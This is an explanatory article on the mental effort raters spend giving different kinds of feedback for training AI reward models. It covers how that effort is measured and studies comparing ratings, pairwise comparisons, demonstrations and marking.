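# The mental effort of giving feedback to AI systems: implicit, explicit, reactive and proactive feedback compared

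## The four kinds of feedback and the claims made about their effort

Reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to get the highest total it can. This works for a board game, where winning is easy to define, but it works badly for a household robot, because a rule that rewards clear floors also rewards pushing everything under the sofa. In reward learning, people give feedback on what the system does, and a second program, the reward model, learns from it to predict how they would score any behaviour. The system then trains to score well on those predictions. Anyone who gives the feedback is called a rater, whether a paid annotator, a robot's owner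 or a chatbot user.

Two examples will recur. In one, a rater reads a question and two chatbot answers and picks the better answer. In the other, a robot that already knows how to clean and tidy arrives in a new home, and its owner has to teach it where the cups go and which surfaces need a special cleaning product. The owner may rate its work in an app, show it the right way, scold it, or wince. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same pair of examples, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

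*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as a loop. The software selects some recorded behaviour, usually two stretches of it, and shows it to a rater for feedback. It adds the rater's answer to a data set, then adjusts the reward model to give higher scores to the options that raters chose, allowing for some randomness in their choices. The AI system then practises using the updated scores, which produces new behaviour for the next query.

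Human effort is a large part of the reason for this detour. A person could in principle score every action directly, but Kaufmann and colleagues name the effort as the main obstacle, because someone would have to supply a number at least once per run of the task. A trained reward model can score behaviour that no person has looked at, so training no longer has to wait for a human. The attention of the raters who teach the model is still scarce, and how much the model can learn from it depends partly on the kind of feedback they give.

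### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up. Working memory holds what someone is consciously handling at the moment, and the usual figure for its capacity is about seven new items, plus or minus two (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*). Load rises when the items depend on one another, because the person must keep them all in mind together. For example, a rater who compares two long answers to a medical question has to hold the claims of each, check them against one another and weigh accuracy against tone. An interface that shows one answer at a time adds to the load, since the rater must remember one answer while reading the other. Psychologists call load from the material intrinsic and load from its presentation extraneous. A better interface can remove extraneous load, but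 intrinsic load falls only if the task changes or the person learns more.

The effort of giving feedback depends heavily on what the person already knows. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, note that a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as a single item, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from squiggles. The limits of working memory all but disappear for material already stored in long-term memory, and Sweller and colleagues regard measures of complexity that ignore the person's knowledge as largely useless. If they are right, no kind of feedback takes a fixed amount of effort. Guiding a robot arm with a joystick may overload a beginner but take little effort from someone who has done it for a month. A pharmacist can dismiss a wrong answer about drug doses at a glance. Any claim that one kind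 of feedback is harder than another therefore needs to specify who is giving it.

Some psychologists separate load from mental effort. *Cognitive Load and Foreign-Language Anxiety in Second-Language Learning*, for example, defines load as the momentary demand on working memory and effort as what the learner invests. Work on feedback to AI systems tends not to distinguish them. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure a rater's effort partly with a cognitive-load questionnaire. From here on, "load" and "effort" mean the same thing.

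### Two distinctions, four kinds

The four kinds of feedback form two pairs, and either kind from one pair can combine with either kind from the other. Explicit and implicit feedback differ in how the person expresses a judgement. Explicit feedback is a deliberate input that the system can use as it stands, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a demonstration. Implicit feedback is a signal that another model has to interpret first, such as a facial expression or the wording of a complaint. Reactive and proactive feedback differ in who starts the exchange. Feedback is reactive when the person gives it because the system asked, and proactive when the person volunteers it.

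| | Reactive (the system asked) | Proactive (the person volunteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit (usable as it stands) | A rater picks the better of two chatbot answers | The robot's owner opens an app and marks its last action as wrong |
| Implicit (needs interpretation) | The robot asks whether the table is clean enough, and software judges from the owner's spoken reply how satisfied the owner is | A chatbot user rephrases a request that the model misunderstood |

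The last of these cells may look odd because it includes messages that users type on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a scheme by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that sorts chatbot users' follow-up messages into praise, rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for clarification. The paper counts all of them as implicit feedback. They fit the definition because software still has to work out from ordinary text whether the user was pleased.

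Here, "proactive" describes the person giving feedback. Many papers on chatbots and software agents instead use it for systems that ask questions, which makes the user's answers reactive feedback. According to *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), the term "proactive agent" has long been associated with agents that ask follow-up questions. *Morae* (2025) introduces an agent that "proactively asks" blind and low-vision users to confirm choices, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an assistant's clarifying questions as proactive. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) contrasts proactive systems with traditional reactive ones and notes that the field still lacks a shared definition. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses the word as we do here, for humans who "proactively" provide instructions, critiques or demonstrations.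 Coroiu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "system-initiated" and "user-initiated".

### The framework of Metz and colleagues

Metz and colleagues built their framework in rounds. They began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on feedback in reinforcement learning, and finished with a keyword search of neighbouring fields and a final survey of 141 papers. Four core contributors discussed how to divide up the material, and six experts joined an open session. The framework, first posted in November 2024, has nine dimensions for describing feedback and seven qualities for judging it.

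Two of the dimensions are the distinctions in the table, and each has a formal definition. Suppose the interface records a measurement *m*, which might be a button press, a sentence or a camera image. To learn from it, the system needs a translation φ that turns *m* into two things: the behaviour that the person judged, which Metz and colleagues call the target, and a number that says how good it was. Feedback is explicit when the translation is trivial,

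φ(*m*) = *m*,

and implicit when it takes a model with parameters θ,

φ<sub>θ</sub>(*m*) ≠ *m*.

A slider set to 4 out of 5 is already a score, but a comment such as "I was not satisfied with the behaviour" must first be converted into one, for example by a sentiment classifier that assigns it a −1.

The reactive/proactive dimension, called engagement, depends on who picks the target. In reactive feedback, the system draws the target from a known distribution *T*. In proactive feedback, the person draws it from their own distribution, *T*<sub>H</sub>, which differs from *T* and is unknown to the system. Who picks the target also affects what the feedback means. Someone who clicks an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down has probably had a strong reaction, and someone who could have objected but stayed silent may have approved.

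The two definitions concern what a machine must do with a signal and who chose the item, so nothing about effort follows from either. An earlier classification by two members of the same team, in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022), had no category for effort either. It sorted feedback by whether it is direct, whether it comes in real time and whether it instructs or evaluates, though they noted that a user's energy and motivation might change during the interaction.

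The 2024 framework treats effort separately, as a quality called ease, which is the cognitive effort and time that a piece of feedback takes. Its three levels are no conscious effort, low effort for simple and brief interactions, and high effort for feedback that requires concentration or creativity. Metz and colleagues describe the first level as "unconscious or reactive", presumably with reflexes in mind. The wording is awkward because a rater who answers a query about two long chatbot answers is reactive by their own definition but is plainly making a conscious effort.

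### Three claims about effort

In their discussion of ease, Metz and colleagues make three claims. They soften the first with "typically" and the second with "generally", and state the third flatly:

- Implicit feedback needs little or no conscious effort, and so suits long sessions.
- Explicit feedback demands more thought, above all when the person has to demonstrate or describe something.
- Reactive feedback is quicker and easier than proactive feedback, because a person who volunteers must also pay attention and spot the right moment.

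These claims about effort are best read as hypotheses, because Metz and colleagues ran no experiment on effort and cited none in the passage that contains the claims. Later in the same paper they write that in judging feedback "we should not rely on gut feeling or scale alone", and they call for rigorous experiments with human subjects. In their follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025), they trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten environments, but software generated all of the feedback, so the study could not measure human effort.

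Kaufmann and colleagues similarly call interactive feedback, such as answers to queries, "much easier to provide than demonstrations". In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe preference queries, in which a robot asks which of two behaviours a person prefers, as a "low-effort channel", but add that the person has to know what to attend to. When each query included an explanation that pointed out the relevant features, the robot recovered people's preferences significantly better. This suggests that a query without an explanation leaves the person some work to do, even if answering it takes only a click.

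### Implicit feedback can be deliberate

The claim about the effort of implicit feedback is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Metz and colleagues count gestures and natural language as implicit feedback, alongside physiological signals. A twitch of the mouth takes no effort, but telling a robot to stop and use the vacuum cleaner first requires noticing the mistake, knowing the remedy and putting it into words. Both are implicit by the formal definition because a model must interpret them. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that implicit feedback can be conscious, but their one-line definition of the dimension uses a different criterion, whether the person gives the feedback deliberately.

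The overlap can make the claims contradict each other. For example, an owner might tell the robot never to fold shirts because they go on hangers. As a description, this should be among the most demanding kinds of feedback, but as natural language it should be implicit and nearly effortless. Metz and colleagues also classify spontaneous reactions, such as frowns, as implicit and proactive, so a frown should take no effort according to one claim and extra attention according to another. Common sense is enough to resolve the case of the frown, but the framework has no rule for doing so.

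Kaufmann and colleagues define implicit feedback differently, as a side effect of something the person was doing for another purpose, and they classify natural language as explicit. Under their definition, the claim that implicit feedback takes little effort is true almost by definition, because the person would have done the same thing anyway. Under the definition of Metz and colleagues, it is an empirical claim, and a doubtful one for speech. It may well seem plausible partly because some readers have the side-effect definition in mind.

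Even clicks and skips, the standard examples of feedback as a by-product, can be deliberate. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some users quickly skipped posts they disliked, or clicked on posts to get more of the same, expecting the algorithm to interpret these actions correctly. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. The platform records only a click or a skip and has to infer what it means, while the user is acting on a theory of how the algorithm behaves. The interviews did not measure effort, but they show that feedback can be implicit without being effortless.

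### Keeping the comparisons clean

The claim that queries are easier is also hard to test because proactive and reactive feedback can take different forms. Metz and colleagues classify demonstrations and corrections as proactive, and ratings of a finished task as reactive. Someone who compares volunteered with requested feedback may therefore also be comparing demonstrating with rating, and either distinction could explain a difference in effort.

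Coroiu and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the type of feedback constant. Their 44 participants sorted crates in virtual reality for up to 15 minutes and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether a robot co-worker kept enough distance from others. One group had to answer a prompt after every third crate, while the other could open the same prompt whenever they liked. The prompted group gave about nine answers each and the other group about five. There was no credible difference in cognitive load between the groups, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real difference in either direction. The prompted group still gave nearly twice as many answers with no detectable extra load, which counts mildly in favour of prompts, although its answers were a poorer guide to how safe people had felt.

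## How a rater's mental effort is measured

Nobody can observe mental effort directly, so every claim about it, including the comparison by Coroiu and colleagues, depends on a questionnaire, a clock or a body sensor.

### The Paas scale

The shortest instrument is a single question that the psychologist Fred Paas published in 1992. After a task, people rate how much mental effort they put in, from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). Learning Lab at the University of Duisburg-Essen lists the scale's retest reliability as 0.90, which means people who answer twice tend to give similar ratings.

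A single number is quick to collect but hard to interpret, because a 7 could come from two difficult answers or from a badly laid-out page. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the rating. Paas asked how much effort people had invested, while Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, asked how much each way of teaching an AI system "demanded". A rater who glances at two hard answers and picks one at random could truthfully report 2 for effort invested and 8 for effort demanded.

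Researchers also have to decide when to ask raters about their effort. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, had 401 people rate their effort during and after a working-memory task. The ratings given afterwards mostly followed the most effortful moment and the final one. Someone who judges forty easy pairs of answers and then one very hard pair may therefore remember the whole session as hard. Van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues (2012), in *Timing and frequency of mental effort measurement*, ran four experiments on the question and favoured asking repeatedly.

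### NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that measures workload, which Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988) defines as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. The rater scores six things, usually from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The questionnaire has several versions.

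In the full version, the rater also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The weight *w* of a scale is the number of times the rater picked it, from 0 to 5. With *r* for the ratings, the score is

TLX = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*r*<sub>6</sub>) / 15.

The raw version of the NASA Task Load Index omits the pairwise comparisons and takes the plain average of the six ratings. Some researchers also drop scales. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) removed physical demand in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* because their participants, hospital staff reading patient monitors, did nothing strenuous.

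Researchers have long disputed whether the weights are worth the trouble. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the raw and full versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, used the questionnaire to measure the task load of filling it in. Volunteers took a median of 156 seconds to complete the full version and 81 seconds to complete the raw one. Weighting also raised the full group's average score from about 52 to 65 without any change in the underlying ratings, although that group had only seven people.

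### A worked example

Suppose the owner of the household robot teaches it to set the table in two ways. She watches two videos of its attempts and picks the better one, and she also guides its arm through the task by hand. Her ratings, which are invented, might look like this:

| Scale (higher means more load) | Comparing two videos | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 75 |
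| Time pressure | 40 | 35 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 45 | 25 |
| Effort | 60 | 70 |
| Frustration | 45 | 35 |
| **Sum** | **270** | **270** |
| **Raw score (sum ÷ 6)** | **45** | **45** |

The totals are equal, but the comparison took mostly mental effort and the demonstration mostly physical effort. Hart and Staveland warned that two ratings that seem comparable can reflect different underlying phenomena. For cognitive load, the first score to look at is mental demand, which was 75 for the comparison and 30 for the demonstration.

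The comparison and the demonstration would no longer tie under the other versions of the questionnaire. Without physical demand, the averages are 53 for the comparison and 39 for the demonstration. If the owner's choices among the 15 pairs give mental demand a weight of 5, effort 4, frustration 3, performance 2, time pressure 1 and physical demand 0, the full scores are 59 and 41. If a paper reports a total without naming the version, readers can't tell how the total was calculated.

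Raters often make mistakes on the performance scale because it runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high. If the owner misreads it and marks 75 for a demonstration that pleased her, her raw score for guiding the arm rises from 45 to 53.

Even a correct NASA-TLX score is hard to interpret on its own. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and two samples of people who only waited and scored 12 and 15. It also cites evidence that ratings do not rise linearly with workload, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60. Hart thought the field was still far from a general threshold above which workload is too high.

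### Reaction times and response times

The secondary-task method uses reaction time to estimate mental effort, so raters don't have to judge their own. The rater does a small extra job alongside the main one. In the experiment by Koppol and colleagues, people pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A longer average delay suggests a higher load, because a person whose working memory is busy takes longer to notice the color change.

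Giving raters a second task measures their load as it happens, but the task also adds load, and a rater can neglect either task in favour of the other. The type of second task also affects the result. Babaei and colleagues describe multiple resource theory, which holds that two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a listening task do. If so, a visual second task, such as responding to a pink circle, would slow people more while they watch robot videos than while they listen to a chatbot read its answers aloud, even if both judgements were equally hard.

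Response time on the main task is simpler still to measure, since software can log the seconds between an item appearing and the rater answering. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, similarly use the length of a demonstration as a proxy for teaching effort, but their results show that the two are only loosely related. Eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. Gestures took longer on average than the joystick on every task (38 seconds against 26 for picking up a peg), yet participants rated the two methods about equally mentally demanding, at 3.7 and 3.9 out of 7.

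Response time also includes time that has little to do with thinking. Watching a 30-second video takes 30 seconds, even if it is easy to judge. Response times also fall when tired raters stop reading the answers properly.

### Physiological measures

Said and colleagues list heart rate, breathing rate, skin resistance, blinking and pupil diameter as physiological measures of workload. To measure workload from pupil diameter, researchers film the rater's eyes and look for widening relative to a resting baseline. Filming is continuous and does not interrupt the rater, so researchers could in principle use it to identify which paragraph of a long answer increased the rater's effort.

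Pupil size and heart rate also respond to many things other than mental effort. Pupils respond far more strongly to light than to mental effort, so a cut from a dark scene to a bright one can hide the effect of effort. Heart rate rises with anxiety and with physical exertion, such as pushing a robot arm. These measures therefore suit a laboratory with constant lighting much better than a study of thousands of annotators working at home.

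### Load from the task and load from the interface

None of the measures described so far separates intrinsic load, which comes from the task, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. This makes feedback types hard to compare, because each usually comes with its own interface. If raters find demonstrations harder than ratings, the reason may only be that the joystick used for demonstrations is harder to use than the buttons used for ratings. The results of Vanc and colleagues suggest that the interface can have a large effect. Their participants all gave demonstrations on the same tasks, but mental demand averaged 1.7 out of 7 for guiding the arm by hand and 3.9 for the joystick, which had the lowest physical demand of the three interfaces. A comparison of demonstrations with ratings could therefore come out differently depending on which of these interfaces the researcher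 chose.

One remedy is to make the interfaces as alike as possible, as Koppol and colleagues did with the number of buttons, the controls and the length of tasks. Another is to ask about each kind of load separately. *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*, by Leppink, Paas and colleagues, presents a ten-item questionnaire that does this for learners. Researchers would have to adapt it for raters.

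### Why the measures disagree

These instruments may not all measure the same thing, since their results do not always rise and fall together. Babaei and colleagues gave people NASA-TLX and a second workload questionnaire after the same typing task, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. They conclude that "mental workload" may be only a label for whatever a given questionnaire records.

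DeLeeuw and Mayer (2008) had a less sceptical explanation, that different measures are sensitive to different kinds of load. Their participants watched a narrated lesson about an electric motor. Adding redundant on-screen text, a form of extraneous load, most clearly affected reaction times in a secondary task. Making the sentences more complex, which raises intrinsic load, most clearly affected ratings of effort. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *A comparison of three measures of cognitive load*, lists one replication attempt, by Zu and colleagues in 2020, as successful. If the pattern holds for raters, slow reactions would point to a clumsy interface and high effort ratings to a hard judgement. The two measures could then rank feedback types in opposite orders without either being wrong.

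Koppol and colleagues, whose measures also disagreed, suggest a more mundane cause. People spent longer on the kinds of feedback they rated as more demanding, which may have given them more chances to respond to the circle. For example, a rater might spend 40 seconds searching a video for the moment when a robot went wrong, and react to the circle at once because she has time to glance at it between replays. During a five-second comparison, she never looks away from the videos, so she reacts more slowly. Her reaction times would make the search look easier than the comparison, even though the search was more demanding.

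The instruments also measure load over different periods. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates the peak, average and accumulated load of a task. A hundred easy ratings can add up to a large total load even if the average is low, while a single difficult demonstration can have a high peak but a small total. Reaction times sample the load at the moments when the circle changes. A questionnaire at the end combines peak, average and total load in unknown proportions.

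### Frustration, confidence and agreement

Besides task time, researchers record several other things that are easy to confuse with effort. NASA-TLX includes frustration in its total, so an irritating interface raises the score even when the task needs little thought. Effort and unpleasantness can also move in opposite directions, as in Hsu and colleagues' working-memory task, where people reported less effort and more discomfort as the task went on.

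Confidence tends to go with low workload. In 1,160 questionnaires from 128 anaesthesia staff, Said and colleagues found lower workload scores when people were more confident of their diagnosis. But confidence in an answer is different from the effort of reaching it. Someone can spend an hour checking a calculation and end up certain, or guess in a second and know it was a guess.

Agreement between raters is an even weaker measure of mental effort. Two people may instantly disagree about which of two poems they prefer, but need half an hour's work to agree on which of two programs contains the bug. Low agreement can come from overloaded raters, but also from vague instructions or differences in taste.

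### What a sound comparison needs

In a study comparing types of feedback, each person should try all of them, because one person's 60 may be another's 40. In the typing experiment by Babaei and colleagues, 98 people did either an easy or a hard version of the task. The hard version took about twice as many steps per letter, yet its average raw NASA-TLX score was 48, against 52 for the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty*, each participant instead rated four levels of effort, and the ratings rose significantly at every step on all six scales, with one exception. The tasks were different, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that researchers who compare separate groups, as Coroiu and colleagues did, can easily miss a real difference.

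When each participant tries every type of feedback, the order can distort the results. People improve with practice, and Hart notes that an experience just before a task can affect how people rate that task. The usual solution is counterbalancing, in which equal numbers of people follow each order. The items should also be similar in length and difficulty across feedback types. If the comparisons involve subtle differences and the single ratings involve obvious failures, the results reflect the choice of items more than the type of feedback.

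Sessions also need to be long enough for people to tire. Koppol and colleagues counterbalanced the order, but each participant answered only five questions per type of feedback. That is enough to show which type feels harder at first, but an annotator may judge answers for hours, and a type that is easy for five items may be exhausting after two hundred.

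## The effort of judging: ratings, comparisons and finding faults

To judge a piece of work, a rater has to take it in, remember it, apply a standard and choose an answer. How much effort each step takes depends on the question. Suppose the robot's owner is judging videos of it clearing the table. To give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, she watches one video and decides whether the result was good enough. To say which of two videos is better, she has to watch both and remember the first while she watches the second, but she can compare them with each other instead of deciding what "good enough" means. To mark where the robot went wrong, she watches only one video, but she has to judge every moment of it and will probably replay parts.

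Comparing texts involves a lot of matching. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks the choice between two chatbot answers into several activities: understanding the conversation, reading both answers, finding the parts that correspond, deciding which answer handles each part better, and combining those judgments into a choice. Two ten-sentence answers have 100 pairs of sentences that might correspond, and two twenty-sentence answers have 400. A thorough rater's work could therefore grow faster than the length of the text.

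### Four features of a question

Koppol and colleagues describe a request for feedback with four numbers. Query size is the number of actions the rater has to look at. Response size is the number of items in the rater's answer. Intervention options are the ways of choosing which parts of the behaviour to respond to. The last number is how many different answers the rater could give. For behaviour that lasts *T* steps, the values are:

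| Kind of feedback | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | *T* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | *T* | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Comparison of two items | 2*T* | 2 | 0 | 2! = 2 |
| Ranking of *N* items | *N* × *T* | *N* | 0 | *N*! |
| Critique (marking good or bad parts) | *T* | 0 to *T* | 2<sup>*T*</sup> | 2<sup>*T*</sup> |

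A comparison has a response size of 2 because the rater puts two items in order. A critique has 2<sup>*T*</sup> possible responses because the rater can mark or leave out each of the *T* steps in a run. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible critiques.

Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise with response size and with the number of possible responses. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, since nobody considers every possible answer. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a rater who sorts them efficiently needs at most 22 pairwise comparisons, and four items need at most five. The interface also matters, since a slider that lets the rater mark only one unbroken stretch of a 20-step run reduces the possible responses from about a million to 210. The four numbers also leave out the content being judged, so a thumbs-up for a clean table and a thumbs-up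 for a mathematical proof can look equally easy.

### Four kinds of feedback in one experiment

Koppol and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in an online study. They recruited 150 people and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half of them taught a simulated lunar lander to land upright between two flags, and the other half worked with one-word captions for photographs. Each person tried all four kinds of feedback and answered five questions of each kind.

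| | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a caption |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Judge a video of one flight | Judge one caption |
| Comparing | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a flight with a slider | Select the parts of the image that best justify the caption |

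The researchers took nine measurements. They recorded reactions to the pink circle, ratings of mental effort, how long each answer took and how confident people were in it. After each kind of feedback, people rated their frustration, the ease of use, unnecessary complexity and their overall confidence. At the end, they ranked the four kinds by preference.

Marking did worst on nearly every measure. In both domains, people rated it more effortful, more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than each of the other three, and they took the longest to do it. They also ranked it last.

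A thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the easiest kinds of feedback to give. People who judged lander videos found comparing them more effortful than giving a thumb rating, took longer over it and were less confident in their answers, but they still preferred comparing. With captions, the difference in reported effort was not significant, but people were again less confident when comparing and thought it more needlessly complex.

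The results for demonstrating don't fit the claim that demonstrations are the most demanding kind of feedback. People did not rate demonstrating as significantly more effortful than thumbs or comparisons in either domain, and they rated it as less effortful than marking in both. The lander group liked it best. If effort depended on the number of possible responses, demonstrating should have been among the hardest, because four keys at every step allow an enormous number of flights. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts, so a pilot doesn't consider every possible flight and someone typing a caption doesn't go through every word they know.

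The reaction times conflict with some of these ratings. With captions, people reacted to the circle fastest while marking, which fits Koppol and colleagues' explanation that long tasks leave more time to glance at it. In the lander task, people reacted more slowly while demonstrating than while giving thumbs. This is the only result that supports the claim about demonstrations, but the delay may have more to do with handling the keys than with mental effort, since flying the lander and responding to the circle both required key presses. The effort ratings are probably more reliable here, because they agree with the response times and the frustration scores.

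The experiment is enough to reject the claim as a general rule, but it is weak evidence about difficult demonstrations, because Koppol and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest version of each kind of feedback. Typing "library" under a photograph is very different from writing a model answer to a legal question. The result for marking is limited too, because people had to find the best part of a flight, which is vague, whereas a crash may be easy to find. The slider and the grid may also have been more awkward to use than buttons.

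### Ratings against comparisons

Several studies found that comparing was quicker than rating, at least when the rating scale had more than two levels. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people scored from 1 to 5 how well captions fitted images. They also chose between two captioned images, and between two captions for one image. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people judged paintings. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge legal documents written by an AI model. For each task, a lawyer either scored three drafts against an expert's list of criteria, called a rubric, or compared them in pairs.

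| Material | Time to rate one item | Time to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings (*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*) | 25–29 seconds | 8–14 seconds |
| Image captions (Minni and colleagues) | 10.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Legal drafts, with a rubric (Yang and colleagues; medians) | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A comparison doubles the material to review but gives the rater a standard to judge against, which may explain both these times and the lander result. Paintings are quick to view and hard to score, so comparing them has a clear advantage. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down works better for videos of landings, which take a while to watch but are easy to judge. Captions fall in between. Minni and colleagues found no significant time advantage for comparisons, but argue that the decision itself must have been quicker, since comparing involved about twice as much reading.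 Their participants also said they sometimes had to reread a caption to decide where it belonged on the scale.

This account is a guess based on a handful of studies, and some of their numbers are weak. The painting study reports identical times for judging a picture's beauty and judging how much people liked it, perhaps because raters answered both questions together. The legal study compares one choice with many small judgements, since its rubrics awarded points for elements of structure, style and substance and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. A single score out of five would surely have been faster.

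The lawyers also saw each draft in two of the three comparisons, so they had less new text to read as they went on. But this doesn't explain away the difference, because both methods covered the same number of drafts. Based on median times, three drafts took about 6 minutes to compare in pairs and about 14 minutes to score.

The comparisons were also more accurate. Yang and colleagues had told the AI model to write drafts at three levels of quality. In comparisons, the lawyers preferred the draft from the higher level 67% of the time, while the rubric scores put the two drafts in the right order 54% of the time, with ties counting as half. In the caption study, raters agreed on 95% of choices between captioned images, compared with 85% when the researchers turned the ratings into choices. The choices were easy, though, because many of the captioned images were far apart in quality, by an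 average of 2.6 points on the five-point scale.

### How raters read two answers

A response time doesn't show what a rater was doing. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) traced the reading itself. They took 1,000 conversations from a public data set and asked 300 people to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Each person judged ten conversations, and three people judged each conversation. A conversation and its two answers averaged 356 words in total. The software blurred the text, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal the words, so the cursor's path recorded what each person read, in what order and for how long.

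In 54% of trials, participants went back to a section they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected answer in 25%. Those who reread anything usually finished on their chosen answer, apparently as a last check. Participants also skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially one they rejected, which suggests that they often decided before they finished reading.

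De Langis and colleagues then compared these patterns with how often raters agreed. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The researchers interpret rereading as careful review, and long or circular reading as a sign of indecision.

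That interpretation is plausible, but the study cannot establish causation. If two answers are almost equally good, people will tend to read them for longer and also disagree about them, even if the extra reading improves their judgement. Telling raters to reread might therefore not increase agreement. The differences are also small. For two answers of average length, the gap in reading speed adds up to about six seconds. The method may also have changed how people read, because several participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, and rereading takes more effort when the text has blurred again.

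People who agreed had not read more of the text than people who disagreed. But agreement is a poor test of whether skipping is harmless, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph can agree and both miss a serious mistake in it.

### Long answers

Reading can take up most of the judging time when answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators difficult questions about a document, each with two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the whole job took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

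This seems to contradict the finding that marking is the hardest kind of feedback. One difference is that these annotators had to read both answers closely to compare them, so they had already done much of the searching. CH-Wang and colleagues make a similar point. The marking also required less precision. Annotators could mark as many passages as they liked, and a passage averaged about 80 words, whereas the lander group had to find the best part of a flight.

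Still, the 9% figure looks low. A typical pair of answers ended up with about ten marked passages and forty ticked reasons, which is a lot for 36 extra seconds. Either annotators did most of the marking as they read, or the two averages come from work that was not fully comparable. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues note that this need not mean real disagreement, since an annotator may leave out a fault she would accept if someone pointed it out.

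Length can also sway raters. Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 further comparisons, in which they rewrote the lower-quality legal draft to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the amount by which the lawyers' original preference for the better drafts exceeded chance. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good draft as much as being shorter hurts it. Preferring longer drafts can be reasonable, because a draft that covers more exceptions will usually be longer. But this preference may help explain why the comparisons were so fast. Comparing may save effort partly because raters read less than they should.

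A better interface can do some of the matching. Shi and colleagues built one in which a language model splits each answer into short, single-fact claims. The software then fades the less relevant claims and draws lines between similar ones. In a test with 160 people, participants agreed with the data set's label 66.3% of the time with this interface and 61.6% with ordinary text. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who had been completely certain. The labels are imperfect, however, because they come from the data set that de Langis and colleagues used, in which only one person had originally judged each item.

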